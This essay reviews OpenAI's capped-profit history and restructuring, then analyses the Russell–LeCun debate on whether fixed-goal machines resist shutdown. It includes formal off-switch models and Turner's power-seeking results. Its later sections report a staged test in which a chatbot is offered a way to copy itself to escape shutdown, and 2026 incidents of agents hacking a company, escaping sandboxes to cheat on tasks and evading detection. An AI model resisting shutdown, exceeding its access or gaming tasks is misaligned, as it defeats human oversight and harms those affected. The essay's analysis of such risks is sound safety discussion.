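Ben Recht, a machine learning professor at Berkeley, was scornful for a different reason from the people who felt betrayed. He told Kahn that people had been fooling themselves if they believed Elon Musk and Sam Altman, two of OpenAI's founders, were setting up a nonprofit for the good of mankind. He called OpenAI "this weird Silicon Valley vanity project". He also pointed out that Microsoft already had one of the most respected private research institutions in the world, so it was unclear why Microsoft needed OpenAI.

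The legal scholar Gad Weiss offers a plausible answer in the law article *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, arguing that large technology companies often invest in AI startups to get early access to new technology or to find customers for their own services. A profit cap does not limit either benefit. Microsoft could earn money from products built on OpenAI's models and from OpenAI's cloud bills, whatever the cap was. Critics in March 2019 had argued about whether a 100x cap was too high, but even a much lower cap would have left a lot of profit outside the limit for an investor like Microsoft.

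Weiss adds that a cap can give owners less reason to accept losses today for the sake of a large future success, because they cannot gain much from it. Those losses could include the cost of being careful about safety.

### What became of the cap

The fear that OpenAI would loosen the cap came true. The Economist reported in 2023 that a rule change would raise it by 20% a year from 2025. At that rate, a cap of 100 times would exceed 1,000 times, the figure critics had worried about, after 13 years.

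In late 2024, before the schedule had much effect, OpenAI went further and proposed a restructuring. Reuters reported that a $6.6 billion investment round depended on removing the profit cap within two years. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in May 2025 that the capped-profit structure had made sense when it looked as if one AGI project might dominate, but not in a world with many AGI companies. This is a weak reason for removing a cap, because if competition keeps profits modest, investors will never reach the limit and lose nothing by keeping it.

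OpenAI completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025. The business became OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation, which is a for-profit company that must also pursue a stated public purpose. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation. OpenAI's *Our structure* states that all owners now hold the same traditional stock, which "participates proportionally" in any increase in value. Weiss writes that this could mean the caps are gone or have changed. The first reading is much more natural, since stock that rises in proportion to the company's value has no ceiling.

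In return, the Foundation received 26% of OpenAI Group, worth about $130 billion, and a warrant, which gives it the right to more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. OpenAI describes the extra shares only as "significant". Bret Taylor, who chairs the board, presented the exchange as a gain for the nonprofit, writing in *Built to benefit everyone* (2025) that it now had "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives".

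He has a point. Under the 2019 terms, the nonprofit would have received nothing from a $10 million stake that earned $500 million, whereas the Foundation now owns shares that gain from every rise in OpenAI's value. But if that stake earned $3 billion, the investor would now keep the $2 billion that would once have gone to the nonprofit. The Foundation is probably better off if OpenAI is merely a very successful company, but it may well be worse off if AGI produces the vast fortunes OpenAI talked about in 2019, which were the whole justification for such a high cap.

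The complaint that the cap was too high to matter looks weaker in hindsight. The Foundation's stake implies that OpenAI Group was worth about $500 billion. An investor who bought in at a $5 billion valuation, and whose share was not diluted, would have just reached the 100x cap. Later investors probably had lower caps, and they made their money conditional on removing them, which they would hardly have done if they never expected to reach them. Irpan had assumed that investors would lose their money if OpenAI didn't build AGI, but they did well from the language models OpenAI sold along the way.

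Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft's stake of about 27% in OpenAI was worth around $135 billion and that Microsoft would keep access to OpenAI's technology, including any AGI, until 2032. In 2019, Microsoft's preferred partnership had covered only technology short of AGI.

### What became of nonprofit control

The nonprofit kept its control of OpenAI's business. Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) states that the original plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight, and that OpenAI changed course after the attorneys general of Delaware and California intervened. Both offices have an interest in claiming credit, but Taylor also acknowledged that OpenAI had made several changes as a result of the discussions. Outside critics, including three Nobel laureates, had also signed an open letter, *Not for Private Gain*, arguing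 that the nonprofit should keep control.

Under OpenAI's signed agreement with the California Attorney General (2025), the Foundation holds a special class of shares, Class N. While it holds them, it alone appoints the company's directors and can remove them. On safety and security, those directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. A Foundation safety committee can halt the release of a model, even one that OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow.

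On paper, the safety provisions are more specific than anything OpenAI announced in 2019. Still, the Foundation's board may give up its Class N shares. It must give California 21 days' notice before consenting to a change of control or a change to the company's mission, which gives the state time to object but does not rule out the change.

It is unclear whether the Foundation will use its powers. When the restructuring took effect, seven of its eight directors also sat on the board of the company they were supposed to oversee, and OpenAI agreed only to remove one more of them from the company's board within a year. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) quoted Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen, who called the Foundation's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business.

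That is slightly unfair, because the nonprofit's board did fire Altman in November 2023, though he was back within days. Weiss's article helps explain why formal power can fail like this. A board that answers only to the mission still depends on the people who supply money, computing power and expertise, and it may give in to them if the company would otherwise collapse. The critics of 2019 had worried about board members with a financial stake, but this pressure works just as well on members without one.

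### Musk's lawsuit

Musk left OpenAI's board in February 2018, a year before the capped-profit company existed, and sued in 2024. According to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), he had put $38 million into OpenAI in its first years and accused Altman and Brockman of turning it into a moneymaking business behind his back. The Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI* reported that he sought hundreds of billions of dollars in damages, Altman's removal from the board and an end to OpenAI's for-profit status.

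The case went to trial in Oakland, California, in spring 2026. On 18 May, after two hours of deliberation, a nine-person advisory jury found that Musk had sued too late, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted the verdict. OpenAI had argued that any harm took place before the cut-off dates for the three claims, which The American Bazaar put between August 2021 and August 2022. OpenAI had already announced the company on its website in March 2019, and researchers argued about it publicly the same day.

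The verdict leaves the 2025 structure in place, but it does not clear OpenAI of the charge that it betrayed its founding promise. The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026) noted that the jury had answered only the questions about time limits and never reached the allegations. Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. That announcement is the last reported step in the case. Fortune (2026) reported that the judge suggested an appeal would be difficult, because when Musk's time to sue ran out was a question of fact and the jury had substantial evidence for its answer.

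## Do machines with fixed goals come to protect themselves, as Human Compatible argues?

The disputes over OpenAI were mostly about people who might misuse GPT-2 or get rich from AGI. Stuart Russell was more worried about misalignment. In *Human Compatible*, published in October 2019, he argued that AI researchers had made a basic mistake by building machines around a fixed objective, which people set in advance and the machine treats as complete and certain. He called this approach the "standard model" of AI and compared it to the wish of King Midas, who asked for everything he touched to turn to gold and then could not eat.

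Russell proposed that a machine should aim only to satisfy people's preferences, start out uncertain what those preferences are, and learn about them from what people do. Such a machine would have a reason to ask before doing anything drastic and to let people switch it off.

Reviewers in the Guardian and the Financial Times admired the book. In Nature, David Leslie, an ethicist at the Alan Turing Institute, was unconvinced that machines would ever become a second intelligent species. In The New York Times, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell doubted that a machine could be superintelligent and still lack the common sense to see that its goal was disastrous.

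### From Vanity Fair to Facebook

Russell and Yann LeCun had been at odds for more than two years by then. In March 2017 Vanity Fair ran an article by Maureen Dowd about Elon Musk's fear of AI (Fortune, 2017). LeCun had told the BBC that robots would not turn on people because nobody would build them with human drives such as self-preservation. Russell told Dowd that this was "simply and mathematically false", since a robot told to fetch the coffee "can't fetch the coffee if it's dead". He added that people had explained this to LeCun "in very simple terms". LeCun later complained that Russell had called him stupid. Russell had not used that word, but his tone implied it.

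On 26 September 2019, less than two weeks before Russell's book came out, Scientific American published *Don't Fear the Terminator*, an article by LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador. They argued that people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate because the two went together in the evolution of primates. AI systems did not evolve by natural selection, they said, so they have no survival instinct unless someone gives them one. They pointed to orangutans, which are intelligent but live largely alone, and suggested that the urge to dominate has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence. They thought weapons and lost jobs were much more likely dangers than a robot takeover.

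Zador and LeCun also wrote that intelligence provides the means to a goal but not the goal itself. Russell agreed. The point is also a good answer to Mitchell, because a machine could understand what people value without having a goal that makes it act on that knowledge. However, the article did not address Russell's 2017 argument, which does not depend on a survival instinct.

LeCun shared the article on Twitter, and PennNETS (2019), a University of Pennsylvania account, retweeted him, but the more substantive argument was in the comments under his Facebook post. Ben Pace copied the comments, with light corrections, to the forum LessWrong as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. Instrumental convergence is the thesis that capable agents with very different final goals will share intermediate goals, such as staying switched on. Elliot Olds raised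 it first, writing that an AI told to make as much money as possible on the stock market would resist being shut down, and that he had never seen LeCun address this.

### The coffee robot

Russell replied with a toy Markov decision process, a mathematical model of an agent choosing actions that have uncertain outcomes and rewards. In his example, a robot is rewarded only for fetching coffee. A person has some chance, however small, of switching the robot off first, and the robot has a button that switches off the person. The robot's best policy is to press the button. Russell wrote that LeCun could not address the point because it was "a simple mathematical observation".

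Russell's coffee argument can be written as a formula that shows where the others disagreed with him. Let the coffee be worth 1, and let p be the chance that the person switches the robot off before it delivers. Waiting then has an expected value of 1 − p. Let q be the chance that the robot fails to deliver even after disabling the person, and let c be the penalty for disabling people that the designers have written into the objective. Disabling the person is then worth 1 − q − c, so the robot does it whenever q + c is less than p.

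In the following cases, p is 1%, and the other numbers are only illustrations.

| Case | q | c | Value of waiting | Value of disabling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russell: nothing stands in the way | 0 | 0 | 0.99 | 1 |
| Zador: people fight back | 0.3 | 0 | 0.99 | 0.7 |
| LeCun: the designers add a penalty | 0 | 1 | 0.99 | 0 |

Zador asked who had said that switching off the human was the best solution. Unless the robot was all-powerful, he argued, people might retaliate or build "protector robots" to stop other robots from killing anyone. Russell answered that this was like denying that 2 + 2 equals 4 because one of the 2s might have been a 3. Zador replied that 642 and −638 solve the problem of finding two numbers that add up to 4, but hardly anyone would choose them.

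Russell was right about the model he had defined, although its assumptions matter, as Zador argued. The value of q depends on how capable the robot is, so Zador's objection is strong for a clumsy robot but weakens as the robot gets better at avoiding retaliation. Russell was worried about robots that are good at avoiding it.

LeCun wrote that the dangerous behaviour was "easily avoidable by simple terms in the objective", and that leaving those terms out would be like building cars without brakes. He thought instrumental convergence would matter only in a fantasy world where people were clever enough to build superintelligent machines and foolish enough to give them "moronic objectives with no safeguards".

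Zador accidentally revealed the problem with this answer when he remarked that an all-powerful robot would not need to kill anyone, because it could put an impenetrable forcefield around its off switch. He offered this as a reason to worry less, but Russell pointed out that he also wanted to prevent robots that nobody can switch off. In the formula, the forcefield is a separate option with its own q and c. If the designers penalised only harm to people, its c is zero, and if its q is 0.001, the forcefield is worth 0.999, more than waiting. So the penalty has to cover every effective way of avoiding the switch, including those the designers have not thought of, which is much harder than adding brakes to a car.

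LeCun had two other objections to the coffee example. He wrote that the robot's self-preservation instinct disappears once it has delivered the coffee. That is true, and it is a good reason to prefer tasks that end, but the task of Olds's stock trader never does. LeCun also wrote that instrumental subgoals are much weaker drives than hardwired ones. The motive for avoiding the switch is indeed weak in the formula, worth only p, or a hundredth of a cup of coffee, but it is enough if the robot has no opposing motive.

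### Can people correct a bad objective?

LeCun did not expect designers to get everything right at the start. He thought one would have to be "rather incompetent" not to include a way to add new terms to the objective when a machine misbehaved. He argued that people already do this for one another through education and law, and that it should be easier with machines because engineers can change their objectives directly. He cited his employer, Facebook, which had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier and stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion about two years earlier.

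Russell replied that this "makes my point for me". Facebook's software was not very intelligent, but it reached billions of people for hours every day, and Facebook had still given it the wrong objective. LeCun found the story unremarkable. He said that nobody can foresee every effect of a set of incentives, so people must be able to update objectives and must do so when bad effects appear. He suspected that Russell agreed with this, but thought they disagreed about how likely people were to accidentally build a machine with a bad objective that was both impossible to modify and powerful enough to threaten humanity.

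The Facebook example supports both of them, up to a point. Intelligent people did choose a bad objective, and they did replace it. But the software that ranked posts could not anticipate or prevent the change. A machine that could do both would have the same reason to avoid correction as to avoid the off switch. Reprogramming the coffee robot to fetch tea would be as bad for its present objective as switching it off, because either would stop it from fetching coffee.

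LeCun also claimed that existential threats have to be "explicitly designed as such". Russell answered that nobody designed fossil fuel companies to endanger humanity. People created corporations to maximise profit, he wrote, and fossil fuel companies foresaw global warming five decades ago and ran a campaign that "outwitted the rest of the human race". This is a strong counterexample to LeCun's claim, but weaker evidence about machines, because a company consists of people whom others can sue, tax or persuade. LeCun had already argued, in the same comment as his claim, that making companies work for the common good is a problem of law, economics and policy, not of AI.

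If safeguards failed, LeCun wanted a second machine built solely to disable the first. He was sure it would win, given similar computing resources, because "specialized machines always beat general ones". He compared it to a virus, which can kill a person despite being far less intelligent. Parlons Futur's *The fascinating Facebook debate between Yann LeCun, Stuart Russel and Yoshua Bengio* also preserves his argument that heat and the speed of light limit how much computing fits into a given space, so a smarter machine must be larger, use more power and be easier to attack. This argument assumes that a superintelligence would be one big computer in one place, but software can run in many places at once.

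Yoshua Bengio, who had asked LeCun to answer Russell, suggested that an AI system might become clever enough to foil people's attempts to give it a safe objective. LeCun replied that people could then build similarly powerful AI systems to set the objectives. He compared these to the discriminator in a generative adversarial network, which judges whether another neural network's output, such as an image, looks real. Bengio pointed out that discriminators tend to be biased. If engineers stop training the discriminator but keep training the other network against it, that network settles on a narrow kind of output that the discriminator accepts as real. An AI system that set objectives for another could have similar blind spots.

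Bengio's summary of the thread is still the fairest. He thought the dispute came down to whether people could handle value misalignment, the gap between a machine's objective and what people want. He was not sure they could, though it seemed reasonable to hope so. He suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of success, while Russell would not accept the remaining risk. Bengio also worried that a greedy or foolish person might release a dangerous AI even if safe designs existed, and that people would have less time to notice mistakes as agents became more powerful.

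LeCun's final objection was that the argument was premature. He wrote that essentially no AI system was autonomous, because engineers trained each one in advance and it then carried out its task without regard to the objective. Until someone had at least the beginnings of a design for an autonomous machine, he wrote, people in the debate were "arguing about the sex of angels". Russell replied that one doesn't need to know how a future machine will pursue a fixed objective to see that a machine that pursued it better could be a problem.

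### The off-switch game

Russell and three Berkeley colleagues also expressed his remedy mathematically, as the off-switch game. In the game, a robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and let a person decide whether to allow it. The robot's goal is to satisfy the person's preferences, but it has incomplete information about them.

Suppose the robot believes an action has a 60% chance of being worth +10 to the person and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot defers to a person who knows what they want, the person allows the action if it is good and stops it if it is bad, so deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 on average. The robot therefore does best by leaving the off switch alone, even without an added rule to protect the switch.

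This depends on the person making good decisions. If the person chooses wrongly at a rate e, whether the action is good or bad, the value of deferring falls to 6 − 10e. At an error rate of 10%, deferring is worth 5, which is still better than acting. At 50% it is worth only 1, and the robot does better to ignore the person. The two options are equal at 40%, which is also the robot's own chance of being wrong about the action.

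When the stakes are equal on both sides, the robot should defer to a person only if the person is less likely to be wrong than the robot is. A robot that is 95% sure an action is good should defer only to someone who errs less than 5% of the time. A robot with a fixed objective is the extreme case, because it has no doubt and so gains nothing by deferring to anyone.

Uncertainty about people's preferences gives a robot a better reason to obey than a list of penalties does, but that reason weakens as the robot learns. This is harmless if the robot has learned those preferences correctly. If it has become confident for bad reasons, perhaps because its designers never allowed for the preferences people really have, it will override people when they need to switch it off. Bengio liked Russell's approach in 2019 but said that much more research was needed.

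### What Turner proved

Alex Turner, who had spent the summer of 2019 trying to prove that instrumental convergence exists, thought the Facebook debate was badly confused. He believed both sides should have asked how likely it is that seeking power is the best policy, given an environment and some beliefs about the agent's objective. Russell had built one MDP in which disabling the human was best, and Zador had described others in which it was not, but individual examples are little evidence of how common the problem is.

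Turner's theorems, the first of which he posted that December, cover the general case. Suppose an agent can either accept shutdown, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among three others. If rewards are assigned to the four outcomes at random, each is equally likely to be the best, so staying on is the right choice three times out of four. If staying on offers 99 outcomes instead, it is the right choice 99 times out of 100. Turner proved versions of this for a wide class of Markov decision processes. Under most reward functions, the best policy tends to keep options open, and shutdown removes nearly all of them.

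This supports Russell's view that a machine can resist shutdown without a survival instinct. It doesn't refute LeCun, because designers don't choose objectives at random. They could pick one of the rare objectives under which accepting shutdown is best, and LeCun thought they would. The theorems also apply only to the best possible policy, and training may produce a different one. Turner showed that designers should not expect a machine to accept shutdown by default, so they have to ensure it through deliberate choices about the objective or the training.

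### Tests and break-ins

People have since built the autonomous agents that LeCun said did not exist, and researchers have tested whether these agents resist shutdown. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) criticised one such test, in which researchers told a chatbot to advance renewable energy at all costs and that nothing else mattered. The chatbot then received an email saying that the company no longer wanted to pursue that goal and was shutting it down. The researchers had also spelled out how the chatbot might copy itself to a new server. Geoffrey Hinton concluded, "They want to survive like we do."

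The researchers had, in effect, set c to zero and given the chatbot an escape route with a low q. Such a test can show that a language model will follow Russell's logic when given all the premises. It is poor evidence that models want to survive in ordinary use, and Hinton's wording goes too far. When Quanta asked him whether the model had a survival instinct, he fell back on an argument about subgoals much like Russell's.

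Events outside such staged tests are more informative. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents autonomously hacked the company Hugging Face. Bengio wrote in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (11 September 2026) that in incidents over the previous few months, agents had escaped containment to cheat on assigned tasks, tried to evade detection, and coordinated towards goals nobody had specified, such as launching cyberattacks.

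Breaking out to cheat on a task fits Russell's broader complaint that machines will pursue a stated goal at the expense of things nobody thought to mention. It is much weaker evidence of self-protection, because a model can break into a computer to finish its task without doing anything to stay switched on. Evading detection is stronger evidence, since people tend to stop an agent they catch, but an agent may also hide its cheating just so that its result counts.

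### LeCun, Russell and Bengio in 2026

LeCun has changed his mind the least. He now runs his own company, AMI Labs, and told Fortune that he had "zero concerns" about the incidents (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). He called the incidents "totally preventable" and blamed "leaky and horribly designed" sandboxes, the isolated environments that should have contained the agents. He said the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do."

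He may well be right that better sandboxes would have prevented the break-ins. But in 2019 he had said that only in a fantasy world would people be able to build superintelligent machines and yet be foolish enough to omit the safeguards. The 2026 agents were not superintelligent, and the damage was far from existential, but by his own account some of the most capable laboratories had got the safeguards badly wrong. And *Human Compatible* had warned about machines that do exactly what someone asked, with bad results.

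Russell still argues that developers should have to show their systems are safe before they build more powerful ones. In October 2025 he and Bengio signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it.

Bengio, who acted as mediator in 2019, has moved furthest. He now writes that staying in operation and gaining control help achieve almost any goal, which is Russell's argument. He also argues that language models pick up these tendencies by imitating human writing, which is full of people trying to survive and control their circumstances. That cause hardly came up in the Facebook thread. He expects misbehaviour to get more severe as agents improve, unless developers change how they train them.

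In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) describes an alternative he calls Scientist AI. It is meant to separate understanding the world from having goals in it, much as the laws of physics can be used to predict outcomes without favoring any of them. The training data would mark verified facts differently from things people merely claimed, so that users could ask for the system's own assessment of what is true rather than what a person would say.

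LeCun attacked this in February 2026, after Bengio had spoken at the AI Impact Summit in Delhi. In a post reproduced on the blog *AI Development As Acceleration Stresses Institutional Wisdom* (2026), LeCun wrote that no system can do anything useful without an objective. He agreed with Bengio that language models are "intrinsically unsafe", but for the opposite reason, that they have no objectives and merely emulate the people who wrote their training text. He wants machines built so that they can only fulfil the goals people give them and cannot break their safety guardrails.

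This kind of guardrail is stronger than the penalty c because no reward can outweigh it. But it still has to rule out the forcefield as well as the button, and LeCun does not explain how designers would know that it was complete. His objection to Bengio also treats two kinds of objective as one. Engineers can give a weather model the objective of predicting accurately without giving it any preference for sunshine.

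But people also want AI to do things, not just predict them, and here LeCun has a point. Bengio seems to accept it. In an interview with Wiblin recorded in April 2026, he said an honest predictor could be turned into a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees. Critics of the plan doubt that the guarantees would hold in practice, and think Scientist AI may arrive too late to matter because the leading laboratories are moving so fast.
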